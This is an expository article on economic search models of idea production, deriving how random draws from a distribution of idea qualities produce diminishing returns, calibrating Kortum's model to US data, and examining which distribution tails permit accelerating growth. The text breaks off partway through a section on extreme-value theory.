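# Search models of idea production: why drawing ideas from a distribution gives diminishing returns, and whether it rules out accelerating growth

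## What it means to model research as search

Economists who study long-run growth treat new ideas as its main source, because better techniques let the same workers and machines produce more. Search models are one account of how those ideas arise. A researcher tries a possible technique and learns how good it is, and the economy adopts it only if it beats the technique already in use. Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev modeled this process mathematically in the 1970s, with crop breeding in mind, and in the 1990s Samuel Kortum turned it into a theory of growth for a whole economy. The models offer a reason why ideas might get harder to find. They also bear on whether knowledge can raise its own production enough to make growth accelerate, or whether search rules this out.

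A *draw* is one idea that a researcher tries. Its quality is drawn at random from the *search distribution*, the probability distribution of quality among untried ideas. The *frontier*, A, is the quality of the best idea found so far, and it determines productivity. *Cumulative draws*, K, is the number of ideas tried up to a given date, and *research effort*, R, is the number of researchers (or their equivalent) working at a given time.

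### Keeping the best of many draws

Suppose the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Most draws are then below 1, and about one in 150 is above 5. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) uses a standard formula in which the expected best of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. This gives about 2.9 for 10 draws, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000.

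| Draws so far | Expected quality of the best | Chance that the next draw beats it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.93 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 1 in 1,001 |

The first ten draws bring the frontier to 2.93. The next ninety add 2.26, and the nine hundred after those add 2.30. Each later step takes nine times as many draws as all the earlier ones together but raises the frontier by about the same absolute amount.

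The last column holds for any continuous distribution. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares it to weather records. After K days of measurements, the chance that today is the hottest yet is about 1/K, provided every day is statistically like every other. The middle column depends on the distribution, particularly its *tail*, the probability that a draw exceeds some high value. If the tail is thick, records are just as rare, but each tends to exceed the previous record by more.

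Evenson and Kislev took the idea of research as search from sugarcane breeding. Breeders in Barbados grew seedlings from random crossings and kept the best plants, which is almost literally drawing from a distribution. Their station released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, then one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began crossing plants for specific traits, which in effect gave it a new distribution to draw from. Over the next decade, the new programme produced one commercial variety per 1,800 seedlings for its first five successes and one per 2,700 for the next nine. The old programme, still running at the same station, needed 13,000 seedlings per success. Fourteen varieties are a small sample, but they fit the pattern of returns falling within a population and recovering when the search moves to another.

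### The idea production function

Most of the growth literature skips the individual draws and works with a summary equation, the *idea production function*:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^φ

The left side is how fast the frontier advances, and δ is a scaling constant. Jones explains the two exponents in *Growth and Ideas* (2004).

λ measures the returns to having more researchers at work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1; at λ = 0.5, doubling the researchers raises output by only 41%.

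φ measures the direct effect of the frontier on further discovery. It is a net figure. Past discoveries give researchers better tools and concepts, which Jones calls standing on shoulders, and this pushes φ up. Past discoveries may also leave less to find, which pushes φ down. At φ = 0 the two cancel, and a researcher adds the same absolute amount to A whatever A already is.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, δR^λ/A^β, where β = 1 − φ. β is the rate at which proportional improvements get harder to find. If β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve. β can be positive even when φ is positive, in which case past ideas help researchers, but not enough for a constant research effort to sustain a constant growth rate.

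Now hold research effort constant and let growth start at rate g₀. The equation then implies a growth rate after t years of

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β·g₀·t)

and the sign of β decides everything. Start from 2% a year. With φ = 0 (so β = 1), growth falls to 1% after 50 years and to 0.5% after 150, although the frontier itself never stops rising. With φ = 1, growth stays at 2% forever. With φ = 1.5, it reaches 4% after 50 years, and at year 100 the denominator hits zero.

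*Exponential growth* means growth at a constant percentage rate. *Finite-time blow-up* means that the frontier goes to infinity at a definite date, as it does at year 100 in the last example. No real economy can do that, so a blow-up in a model is best read as very fast growth until something the model omits limits it. *Double-exponential growth* is between the two. The growth rate itself rises exponentially, but the frontier is finite at every date. *Acceleration* means any rise in the growth rate over time, so it includes both double-exponential growth and finite-time blow-up.

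Double-exponential growth appears when φ is exactly 1 and the number of researchers keeps increasing. If research effort grows at a steady rate n, the cases are these:

| | Constant research effort | Research effort growing at rate n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ below 1 | Growth fades towards zero | Growth settles at λn/β |
| φ equal to 1 | Exponential growth | Double-exponential growth |
| φ above 1 | Finite-time blow-up | Finite-time blow-up, sooner |

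The top right cell describes what economists call semi-endogenous growth. Research drives progress, but progress can continue at a steady rate in the long run only if the research workforce keeps growing, usually along with the population.

### Two things that go by the name "fishing out"

Jones illustrates a negative φ with a fishing pond. If the pond holds only 100 fish, each catch makes the next one harder. Similarly, people may find the most obvious ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find. Economists call this the fishing-out effect and often apply the phrase to search models too, although the mechanism there is different.

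In a search model with a fixed distribution, every draw has the same chance of producing an idea of a given quality, no matter how many draws came before it. Researchers discard any idea worse than the best one found so far, so as the best improves, they discard a growing share of what they draw. An outstanding idea could turn up on the first draw, and researchers would then face a long stretch without improvement even though the pool of ideas had not been depleted.

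The other mechanism is that researchers take the easy ideas first. They have some sense of which ideas will be quick or cheap to discover and pursue those, so the ideas that remain are themselves harder to discover. Better knowledge of where to look could therefore change the pace of discovery under this mechanism, but not in the pure random model, where researchers have no such knowledge to improve.

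Both mechanisms raise β, so we can't distinguish them from an estimate of β alone. The sugarcane counts are more consistent with random draws, since breeders could not see a seedling's yield before growing it. Nobody has such clear data for most research.

### The puzzle of growing research and flat results

Economists adopted search models of growth because existing theory did not match the data. Over four decades, US research employment rose sixfold while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) built a search model to explain why.

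The leading theories of the time implied that growth should have risen. As Jones points out, Paul Romer's 1990 model and those that Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and then Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published soon afterwards in effect set φ to 1. Growth then depends on the number of researchers, and if λ is also 1, six times as many researchers should raise growth sixfold, from 2% to 12% a year. Even if duplication lowers λ to 0.5, growth should have risen from 2% to nearly 5%.

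Nothing like that happened. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, puts growth in US income per person at 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already used time series from industrialised countries to reject the prediction that more research means faster growth. He proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the data.

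The patent figures made it worse. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, reports little trend in domestic US patent applications since the 1920s, and no trend between 1952 and 1990 in domestic patents granted to residents of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. (Japan was the exception. Counting foreign patents would also have made the US line slope upwards, and Kortum leaves them out because most of them come from research done elsewhere.)

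Kortum considers three reasons why patents per researcher might fall. Patentable inventions may have become harder to find. They may have become more valuable, so that firms put more effort into each one. Or firms may patent a smaller share of what they invent. In earlier work, using a different model, Kortum had concluded that this smaller share must be part of the explanation. The 1994 model leaves it out, partly because evidence from research managers did not show it, and combines the other two reasons.

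The table of draws shows how search can do this. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n also gives the expected number of records in n draws, and in Kortum's model a draw earns a patent only when it sets a record. So the first 100 draws yield about five patents, and the next 900 yield only about two more. Research effort must therefore keep growing to sustain a steady flow of patents, which is roughly what the data showed.

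### From crop breeding to a theory of growth

Kortum's model had several ancestors, and each handled the drying-up of search in its own way.

Evenson and Kislev modelled a research team that pays for every trial. As yields rise, the expected gain from one more trial shrinks, until even a single trial is not worth its cost and applied research stops. Technology then stagnates for good unless basic research, which is outside the search, shifts the distribution. If basic research advances at a constant rate, technology in use ends up improving at the same rate, however many trials the team runs. More trials only narrow the gap between what science makes possible and what farmers plant.

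*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) applied random search within a fixed population of techniques to manufacturing, where unit costs tend to fall as a power of cumulative output. The model accounts for this curve and for its slow start, irregular steps and eventual end.

In *Searching for Investment Opportunities* (1991), Benjamin Bental and Dan Peled model a firm that spends capital on each technique it samples, then invests whatever capital is left in the one it accepts. A richer economy can hold out for a better technique. In their example with a Pareto tail, where the chance of exceeding x falls as x to the power −θ, growth can sustain itself if capital's share of output plus 1/θ exceeds 1. This is a demanding condition, since with θ = 2 capital's share would have to exceed one half. When the sum does exceed 1, expected growth rates can rise as the economy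 accumulates capital, although the same economy may also end up doing no search and shrinking. The example is special because each period's firm starts its search without inheriting the previous period's best technique. *The Accumulation of Wealth and the Cyclical Generation of New Technologies* (Bental and Peled, 1996) again traces sustained progress to feedback between technical change and wealth.

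Kortum took the search process from Evenson and Kislev and the Pareto distribution from Bental and Peled, and put both in a model of a whole economy in which people choose between research and production. For simplicity, the 1994 version leaves out any effect of past discoveries on the pool of ideas. Kortum did not think such spillovers were unimportant, and the natural extension was to let successful research shift the distribution.

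### Two ways for knowledge to feed on itself

That omission matters for acceleration, because knowledge can raise its own production by two separate routes.

The first is that existing knowledge directly makes each hour of research more productive. The production function represents this effect with φ, and in a search model it means that past success improves later draws. *Innovation as a search process*, a short teaching note on Kortum's model, works through a simple version. With a fixed Pareto distribution and a constant number of researchers, innovations become ever rarer and growth fades to zero. If the minimum quality of a new discovery instead rises in proportion to the frontier, innovations arrive at a constant rate and growth is exponential, which corresponds to φ = 1. This is a strong assumption, because growth would still fade if the minimum rose less than proportionally.

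The second route is through research effort. A higher frontier means more output, which can pay for more research. Bental and Peled's model works this way, with capital as the input that expands. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, raises the longer-term prospect that artificial intelligence could augment or even replace human researchers, in which case research effort might come to depend on technology far more than it does now. The effort feedback, μ, is the percentage by which research effort rises when the frontier rises by 1%. In Kortum's 1994 model μ is zero, because the research force grows only as fast as the population or its skills, and both grow at a rate set outside the model.

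Evidence that φ is below 1, which people often cite against accelerating growth, rules it out when research effort is constant but not when effort rises fast enough as the frontier advances. With φ = 0 and λ = 1, constant effort gives a falling growth rate, effort that rises in proportion to the frontier gives exponential growth, and any stronger response makes growth accelerate. A fixed search distribution therefore limits only how much past ideas directly help produce new ones. How far effort responds depends on what does the research and how quickly an economy can make more of it.

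## Deriving diminishing returns from random draws

If the search distribution is fixed, φ is below 1 and the thickness of the distribution's tail determines its exact value. Kortum derived this link in the 1994 working paper, where it is easiest to see because past discoveries never improve the pool of ideas.

The economy in that paper makes a fixed range of products using only labour. Each researcher has one idea per period on average. Chance decides which product the idea is for, and its quality is a random draw from the search distribution. Researchers therefore cannot seek out products that others have neglected, and a patent owner cannot concentrate on staying ahead in one product. Kortum admits that this assumption is strong and makes it to keep the model solvable. With a very large number of products, luck averages out, so the economy grows smoothly even though each product improves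 in jumps.

K is the number of draws so far per product, and R is research effort per product, so K rises by R each period.

### How often a draw sets a record

Each product has its own record, and an idea earns a patent by beating it. As with the weather records, the latest of K draws sets a new record with probability 1/K whatever the distribution, because every draw is equally likely to be the best. Jones points out that this applies even when quality has an upper limit, although the improvements then become tiny.

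With R draws per period, each with a 1/K chance of success, the flow of patents is

patents per product per period = R / K

which is also the growth rate of K. To keep patents flowing at a constant rate, K has to grow by a constant percentage, so R has to grow by that percentage too. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in US industry grew by 3.6% a year between 1957 and 1989. If research effort grows at that rate indefinitely, each product gets a new patent about every 28 years, while patents per researcher fall by 3.6% a year.

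If research effort is constant, the patent rate t years after the search began is 1/t, however many researchers there are. A larger research force makes more draws each year, but it has also made more in the past, so each new draw is less likely to beat the best one so far.

Kortum tested this relationship in a separate 1993 paper and found that patenting rises with current research and falls with a proxy for the stock of past research, as the formula predicts. This gives some support to the search mechanism but no information about the tail, because the formula is the same for every distribution. To learn about the tail, we also need to know how large the improvements are.

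### Why steady growth needs a Pareto tail

US productivity grew by a roughly steady percentage while patenting stayed flat. If inventors patent a fixed share of their improvements, the average patent must have been a constant percentage improvement on the technique it replaced. In a search model, only one family of distributions keeps the average percentage improvement constant.

Suppose the best technique so far has quality x and a new idea beats it. The *inventive step*, y, is the ratio of the new quality to the old. Write S(x) for the tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x. Among the draws that beat x, the share that beat it by more than a factor of y is

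S(xy) / S(x)

For inventive steps to stay the same size as technology advances, this ratio has to be the same for every x. We can choose units so that the worst possible idea has quality 1. Then S(1) = 1, and at x = 1 the ratio is simply S(y). So, for all x and y of at least 1,

S(xy) = S(x) · S(y)

Logarithms make this easier to solve. If H(u) is the chance that the log of quality exceeds u, the equation becomes H(u + v) = H(u) · H(v). H must therefore fall by the same proportion over every interval of the same length. If it halves between 0 and 1, it halves again between 1 and 2, and so on. The only decreasing function that behaves this way is H(u) = e^(−θu), for some positive θ. In terms of quality itself, this is

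S(x) = x^(−θ)

which is a Pareto tail with exponent θ.

Kortum's proof assumes that the whole distribution of inventive steps stays the same, but a constant average log step is enough. If that average is c at every u, the area under H to the right of u must always equal c · H(u), and again only an exponential function satisfies this.

With θ = 3, half of all patents improve on their predecessor by more than 26%, and one in eight more than doubles its quality. These fractions are the same however advanced the technology already is. The average log step is 1/θ, or one third here. Under the exponential distribution from the earlier table of draws, however, the average absolute step stays constant, so the percentage step shrinks as the technology improves.

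The equation only has to hold for qualities that the economy has not yet reached, so the distribution needs to be Pareto only in its upper tail, as Jones (2004) notes in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*. In that paper, Pareto-distributed ideas also lead to a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which capital and labour earn constant shares of income, and to technical progress that in the long run works entirely by making labour more productive. Economists often assume both separately. The Pareto assumption gains support because it can produce both, though this is hardly direct evidence about the quality of untried ideas.

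The proof also assumes that patent counts are flat, which later counts put in doubt, and that the number of draws grows at a constant percentage rate. Jones shows that thinner tails can also produce steady growth if the number of draws grows much faster than that.

### From draws to the frontier

We can now combine the frequency of patents with their size. K draws produce about ln K + 0.58 patents per product, and each raises the log of the frontier by 1/θ on average. So the log of A is about (ln K + 0.58)/θ, which means that, up to a constant factor,

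A ≈ K^(1/θ)

The same result follows more quickly from the probability that a new draw beats the frontier A. For a Pareto distribution, this probability is A^(−θ), and after K draws it is about 1/K, so A^θ ≈ K.

We say "about" because the frontier is random, and Jones makes this randomness precise. For any continuous search distribution, K times the chance that the next draw beats the frontier varies from product to product, but its distribution approaches an exponential with mean 1 as K grows. With a Pareto tail, some products are therefore ahead of K^(1/θ) and others behind, but the percentage gaps between them do not widen over time.

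The full distribution of the frontier takes one more line. Suppose the number of draws for each product is itself random, following a Poisson distribution with average K. The number of draws better than z then averages K · z^(−θ), and the chance that there are none is

Pr(frontier ≤ z) = exp(−K · z^(−θ))

Statisticians call this a Fréchet distribution. Its average is K^(1/θ) times a constant, which is about 1.35 when θ = 3. The expected frontier is then 13.5 after 1,000 draws and 27 after 8,000.

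The growth rate of the frontier is the growth rate of K divided by θ:

g = (1/θ) · R/K

To compare this with the idea production function, replace K with A^θ. The growth rate is then proportional to R · A^(−θ), and multiplying by A gives

dA/dt ∝ R · A^(1−θ)

So φ = 1 − θ and β = θ. The exponent on research effort, λ, is 1, because two researchers make twice as many draws as one. (In Kortum's own notation λ means something else, namely 1/θ.)

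The teaching note *Innovation as a search process* splits the same process into two parts to show where φ comes from. Researchers beat the frontier at a rate proportional to A^(−θ), and their average gain when they do is A/(θ − 1). A higher frontier therefore makes successes rarer but larger, and the product of the two effects is proportional to A^(1−θ).

In percentage terms, the larger gains never fully make up for the rarity, so φ is below 1 for every positive θ. However thick the tail, a higher frontier is harder to beat, and constant research effort produces a falling growth rate. φ approaches 1 only as θ approaches zero.

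φ is also negative if and only if θ is above 1. Successes then become rarer faster than they become larger, so even the absolute gain from a given research effort shrinks as the frontier rises. At θ = 1 the two effects cancel and φ is 0.

A Pareto distribution has a finite average only if θ is above 1. Kortum assumes this, which makes φ negative. The growth equation would work without this assumption, since the average log step is 1/θ for any positive θ. Choosing θ = 0.5 would therefore give φ = 0.5, but the average quality of an untried idea would be infinite. Even with φ = 0.5, growth would not accelerate under constant research effort.

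If θ = 3, for example, then φ = −2, and doubling the frontier requires 2³ = 8 times as many cumulative draws. If research effort is constant, cumulative draws are proportional to time, and the growth rate t years after the search began is 1/(3t).

| Frontier (year 10 = 1) | Cumulative draws (year 10 = 1) | Year reached with constant effort | Growth rate in that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.3% |
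| 2 | 8 | 80 | 0.42% |
| 4 | 64 | 640 | 0.05% |
| 8 | 512 | 5,120 | 0.007% |

The growth rate is 1/(3t) for any constant number of researchers. An economy with twice as many researchers from the beginning has a frontier 26% higher at every date, but it grows at the same rate. If an economy doubles its research force partway through, growth doubles at once and then drifts back towards 1/(3t). To keep growth steady, research effort must keep rising. If it rises by 3.6% a year, the frontier grows by 1.2% a year and doubles every 58 years.

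These derivations are all in the 1994 working paper or follow from it. Kortum's 1997 article describes draws as the efficiency of production techniques instead of the quality of goods, and it also allows the search distribution to improve. On fixed distributions it contains a broader result than the Pareto formula. According to Jones, Kortum found there that no fixed distribution within the framework turns a constant number of draws per period into exponential growth. (Jones later found an exception, with a tail so thick that Kortum's method excludes it.)

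### Why anyone keeps searching

In the 1994 model, each person chooses between research and a production job. A researcher finds a patent with probability 1/K per period, so research pays as well as a production job only if the average patent is worth K times the wage. As K grows and patents become harder to find, their average value relative to the wage must grow at the same rate to keep people in research.

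A patent owner makes the best version of a product and competes with whoever owns the second best. If the owner's technique is 25% better, the owner can charge 25% more than cost, which leaves a profit of 20% of sales. This profit margin does not shrink over time, because inventive steps stay the same size on average. Sales per product, in units of the wage, grow with the population. If the population grows at rate n, the value of a new patent and K both grow at rate n too. A constant share of people therefore finds research worthwhile.

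As research expands, the risk grows that someone will find a better technique than the one an existing patent covers, so the value of that patent rises at a rate below n. But later patents are of higher quality, which makes them harder to beat. Kortum shows that these two effects cancel exactly, so the value of a newly discovered patent rises at rate n.

Long-run productivity growth is then n/θ, which does not depend on the share of people in research. A subsidy that moved more people into research would therefore raise the level of the frontier but not its long-run growth rate.

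This result holds whether n comes from more people or from a fixed population whose skills keep growing, but either the population or its skills must grow. If neither does, patents stop gaining value while K continues to rise, and people leave research for production until nobody is searching and productivity stops growing. This outcome is worse than the one in the table above, where growth fades but research effort stays constant by assumption.

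Better technology does not prevent this, because it does not make research more attractive relative to production. Labour is the only input to research, and a higher frontier increases neither the number of people nor the chance that a draw yields a patent. It raises what a wage can buy, but not the value of a patent measured in wages. The effort feedback in the model is therefore zero.

For all the parameter values Kortum tries, the market does more research than a planner would choose, for instance 14% of the workforce instead of 12%. The excess comes from markups rather than patent races. Markups hold production workers' wages below the value of what they produce, which pushes too many people into research. Kortum thinks adding knowledge spillovers to the model would probably reverse the result, so the result is a poor guide to whether real economies do too much research.

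### Fitting the model to US data

Kortum compares the model with US data for 1957–1989, using the 3.6% annual growth in industrial scientists and engineers as n. Productivity growth is n/θ, so θ is n divided by measured productivity growth. Manufacturing productivity grew by 2.0% a year, which gives θ = 1.8 and φ = −0.8. Productivity in private business as a whole grew by 1.3% a year, which gives θ = 2.8 and φ = −1.8. These values of θ are somewhat low if researchers also became more skilled, because effective research effort then grew by more than 3.6% a year.

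So far the model fits by construction. A more informative test is to compare how much research people in the model choose to do with how much is actually done. In 1989, US spending on industrial research was 3.3% of total employee compensation, up only slightly from 3.0% in 1957. With θ = 2.8, the model predicts about 14%, roughly four times the actual share, even with a discount rate of 11% a year, which gives the lowest prediction of those Kortum tries. A θ of 1.8 makes the error larger, because a thicker tail makes research more rewarding.

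The alternative is to take θ from statistical studies, which mostly find that a 1% increase in the accumulated stock of research raises productivity by no more than 0.1%. In the model this elasticity is 1/θ, so θ must be at least 10.

| θ | φ | Discount rate | Predicted research share | Annual growth due to research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.8 | −1.8 | 11% | 14% | 1.3% |
| 10 | −9 | 11% | 4.0% | 0.36% |
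| 20 | −19 | 7% | 3.2% | 0.18% |

The higher values of θ bring the predicted research share close to the actual 3.3%. But industrial research then explains only 10–20% of productivity growth, and the rest has to come from a fall in production costs that the model does not explain. So the model either predicts far too much research or leaves most of growth unexplained.

Kortum suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that imitation could bring the predicted share down without a large θ. In the model, a patent loses its value only when someone finds a better technique. Real inventors also lose profits to imitators, which would make research less rewarding.

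Patent renewals give this idea some support. The chance that the best of the first K₁ draws is still the best after K₂ draws is K₁/K₂, so if the total number of draws grows by 3.6% a year, about 3.6% of patents should lose their value each year. In several European countries, owners must pay an annual fee to keep a patent in force. German owners let more than 10% of patents aged five years or more lapse each year, and the French and British figures are similarly high. The comparison is rough because some owners presumably drop patents that still have a little value, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something besides better inventions is destroying patent value.

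There is also reason to distrust the many statistical studies that compare firms, because in Kortum's model a firm's productivity growth is unrelated to its own research. The firm's research adds new high-quality products, while other firms' research makes its weakest products obsolete. Together these raise its average quality at a rate that doesn't depend on how much the firm spends on research. A comparison across firms would therefore find no effect of research for any value of θ. Studies of whole economies don't have this problem, and Kortum thinks studies of industries probably don't either.

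Another weakness is that the calculation assumes a steady state, and the period was not quite one. The number of scientists and engineers grew by 3.6% a year while total employment grew by 1.9%, so their share of the workforce rose from 0.38% to 0.61%, and it cannot keep rising forever. If research effort grew only as fast as employment did, and θ were 2.8, long-run productivity growth would be about 0.7% a year, roughly half the rate that private business achieved.

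The calibration therefore leaves θ anywhere from about 2 to 20. All of these values make φ negative. Since the growth rate is proportional to R · A^(−θ), growth would accelerate only if a 1% rise in the frontier A raised research effort R by more than θ%, which is about 2% at the bottom of the range and 20% at the top.

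## Choosing the distribution: how the tail sets the pace of progress

Every estimate of θ in that calibration depends on the assumption of a Pareto tail, but nobody has observed the distribution of untried ideas. With another tail, β may change as the frontier rises, so an estimate from past data may not hold in the future. Jones provides a theorem that links the frontier to the number of draws for almost any distribution, which lets us compare tails.

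### A theorem about the best of many draws

Take K independent draws from a continuous distribution. As before, S(x) is the chance that a draw exceeds x. The frontier A is the best of the K draws, so S(A) is the chance that the next draw beats it. The theorem is about the product K · S(A). As K grows, the distribution of this product approaches a standard exponential, whatever the search distribution:

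Pr(K · S(A) ≥ m) → e^(−m) for every m ≥ 0

The proof takes four steps.

1. Pick a number m, and let x be the quality that a single draw exceeds with probability m/K.
2. S falls as quality rises. So K · S(A) is at least m if and only if A is no higher than x.
3. A is no higher than x only if all K draws are. Each draw has probability 1 − m/K of being no higher than x, and the draws are independent, so the probability for all of them is (1 − m/K)^K.
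4. As K grows, (1 − m/K)^K approaches e^(−m). With K = 100 and m = 1, it is 0.366, and the limit is 0.368.

In slides on the paper, Jones explains why the shape of the distribution drops out. Each draw can be replaced by the chance that a new draw would beat it. For any continuous distribution, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the best draw has the smallest. With K draws, that smallest chance is about 1/K.

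The theorem requires the qualities of ideas to be independent. They may be correlated if ideas share ingredients, a case Jones leaves open, though the result probably still holds if the correlation fades quickly. K doesn't have to be very large. If the number of draws for each product is Poisson with average K, the formula is accurate even at moderate K, with an error of order e^(−K) from products that have had no draws.

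### Reading the frontier off the tail

A standard exponential variable has an average of 1, so a natural benchmark is the quality at which K · S(A) = 1. Call this the typical frontier. About 37% of products are below it and 63% above. To find it, solve

S(A) = 1/K

for A. This also gives the growth rate. If K rises by 1%, S(A) has to fall by 1%. Let η be the *tail elasticity*, the percentage by which S(x) falls when x rises by 1%. The frontier then rises by 1/η%, so

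growth of the frontier = growth of K / η(A)

If research effort is constant, K = R·t, which grows at rate 1/t. If effort grows at rate n, K eventually grows at rate n too. The tail matters only through η, which equals θ everywhere for a Pareto tail. For thinner tails, η keeps rising as the frontier advances, and for thicker ones it can fall.

| Search distribution | S(x) | Typical frontier after K draws | Growth, constant effort | Growth, effort rising at rate n |
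| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounded (uniform, 0 to 1) | 1 − x | 1 − 1/K | 1/(K·t), fades | n/K, fades |
| Gompertz | exp(1 − e^x) | ln(1 + ln K) | 1/(t · ln K · ln ln K), fades | 1/(t · ln(nt)), fades |
| Normal | falls like e^(−x²/2) | √(2 ln K) | 1/(2t · ln K), fades | 1/(2t), fades |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | ln K | 1/(t · ln K), fades | 1/t, fades |
| Lognormal | normal tail in ln x | exp(√(2 ln K)) | 1/(t · √(2 ln K)), fades | √(n/2t), fades slowly |
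| Pareto | x^(−θ) | K^(1/θ) | 1/(θt), fades | n/θ, steady |
| Log-Pareto | (ln x)^(−α) | exp(K^(1/α)) | K^(1/α)/(αt), depends on α | (n/α) · K^(1/α), accelerates |

The growth formulas are approximations for large K. Jones tabulates the frontier for most of these distributions, but gives growth rates only for a case in which K itself explodes because researchers try combinations of ingredients. The two growth columns are not in that paper. They follow from the theorem by substituting the two paths of K. (The lognormal row also differs slightly: Jones omits the 2 under the square root. For the normal distribution this changes only a constant factor, but inside an exponent it matters more.)

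The lognormal row matters because lognormal and Pareto tails can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the log of quality is standard normal. One draw in a thousand then exceeds 22, one in a million exceeds 116 and one in a billion exceeds 403. These are also the typical frontiers after a thousand, a million and a billion draws. If K grows by 3.6% a year, the growth rate of industrial scientists and engineers in Kortum's data, it takes 192 years to increase a thousandfold. The frontier then grows by an average of 0.87% a year between a thousand and a million draws, and 0.65% a year between a million and a billion.

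So growth slows very gradually. Starting from a thousand draws, it falls from 1.07% to 0.98% over 32 years, the length of Kortum's sample. Ordinary year-to-year variation in productivity would hide a change that small. A few decades of steady growth are therefore weak evidence that the tail is Pareto rather than lognormal, even if the search model is otherwise right.

The tail matters in a similar way in a model where nobody draws new ideas. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), novices inherit skills from experts, and the upper tail of skill is always a rescaled copy of the initial tail. Output grows in the long run only if that initial tail is fat enough. The growth rate then depends on how fat the tail is and on the experts' span of control.

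### Thin tails also shrink the reward for a record

The last column of the table depends on effort rising, and someone has to pay for that effort. In Kortum's model, an inventor's markup is the gap between the best technique and the second best. A Pareto tail keeps the average percentage gap constant.

Eaton and Kortum (2024), in *Technology and the Global Economy*, derive the whole distribution of this gap. The ratio of the second-lowest cost to the lowest has a Pareto distribution with the same exponent θ, whatever the second-lowest cost is. With an exponential tail, the percentage gap shrinks as the number of draws grows. If the average draw is 1, the expected best is about 15% above the expected second best after 1,000 draws and 7.5% above after a million.

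As Jones points out, markups would then fall towards zero, and so would the return to innovation. A market might not sustain research even where a planner would want to. Jones takes this as a reason to look for another theory of markups rather than to reject thin tails. Still, the thin-tailed rows may be too optimistic about how much research is done as well as about what it finds.

### Constant effort can't produce a blow-up, but growth can accelerate

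With constant effort, researchers have made only finitely many draws by any given date, and each draw has a finite quality. The frontier of a product is the best of these draws, so it can't go to infinity at a finite date, however thick the tail. Jones's paper does not state this result, but it follows from the definition of the frontier.

The argument also holds when research effort grows exponentially, or along any other path that keeps the total number of draws finite at every date. With a fixed distribution, the frontier can blow up only if infinitely many draws occur by some finite date. That would require effort to grow without bound by that date, for instance because it rises steeply with the frontier.

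Acceleration is another matter. Running the theorem backwards shows how little a fixed distribution forbids. Choose any rising path for the frontier that is finite at every date and has no upper limit, and let t(x) be the date at which it reaches quality x. With constant effort R, a search distribution whose tail is

S(x) = 1 / (R · t(x))

makes the typical frontier follow that path. For double-exponential growth, where ln A rises exponentially, t(x) is proportional to ln ln x, so the tail has to fall as slowly as 1/ln ln x. This construction is again a consequence of the theorem, not something Jones presents. It says nothing about whether such tails are plausible, and the milder case that Jones does work out is already extreme.

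### A search foundation for Romer's model

In Romer's 1990 model, a constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate. Jones derives the same result from search with a *log-Pareto* distribution, one in which the logarithm of quality has a Pareto tail:

S(x) = (ln x)^(−α)

Setting this equal to 1/K gives ln A = K^(1/α). If α = 1, the log of the frontier is proportional to the number of draws. A constant number of draws per year then adds a constant amount to ln A each year, so A grows exponentially. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, as in Romer's model.

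Suppose researchers try one idea per product per year and S(x) = 0.02/ln x, so that typical growth is 2% a year. The worst possible idea has quality 1.02, and half of all ideas are below 1.04. One in a hundred exceeds 7.4, and one in a thousand exceeds 485 million.

Records are as rare as under any other distribution, but they are large enough to keep growth going. Given the current frontier A, the chance that a record exceeds A² is ln A / ln(A²), or one half, so half of all improvements at least square the quality of the technique they replace.

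Jones works out the case α = 1, which gives constant growth. For other values of α, the same formula gives growth proportional to t^(1/α − 1) under constant effort. The table scales each distribution so that typical growth is 2% in year 50, and includes a Pareto tail for comparison.

| Search distribution | Year 50 | Year 100 | Year 200 | Year 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto, θ = 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
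| Log-Pareto, α = 2 | 2% | 1.4% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Log-Pareto, α = 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Log-Pareto, α = 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% |

With α = 0.5, growth accelerates even though research effort is constant and past discoveries do nothing to improve the pool. The rule that a fixed distribution keeps φ below 1 therefore holds for Pareto tails but not for all tails. To see what happens to φ, write the log-Pareto case as an idea production function:

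dA/dt ∝ R · A · (ln A)^(1−α)

At α = 1 the last factor disappears, and φ is 1. In general, the percentage by which dA/dt rises when A rises by 1% is

φ = 1 + (1 − α)/ln A

which is above 1 whenever α is below 1, but drifts down towards 1 as the frontier advances. That drift is what prevents a blow-up. In the α = 0.5 row, ln A is 2 in year 100, so φ is 1.25 and growth is 4%. An economist who measured both correctly and assumed that φ would stay at 1.25 would forecast infinite productivity in year 200. Growth in that year is in fact 8%. Evidence that φ is above 1 today would show that growth is accelerating under constant effort, but not that it is heading for a blow-up.

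### Why Kortum did not find it

Kortum's 1997 article used the standard theory of extreme values. The theory describes the maximum of K draws after we subtract one number and divide by another, where both numbers may depend on K. If this rescaled maximum settles into a stable distribution as K grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The Pareto tail leads to the Fréchet family, and the normal and exponential tails lead to the Gumbel family.

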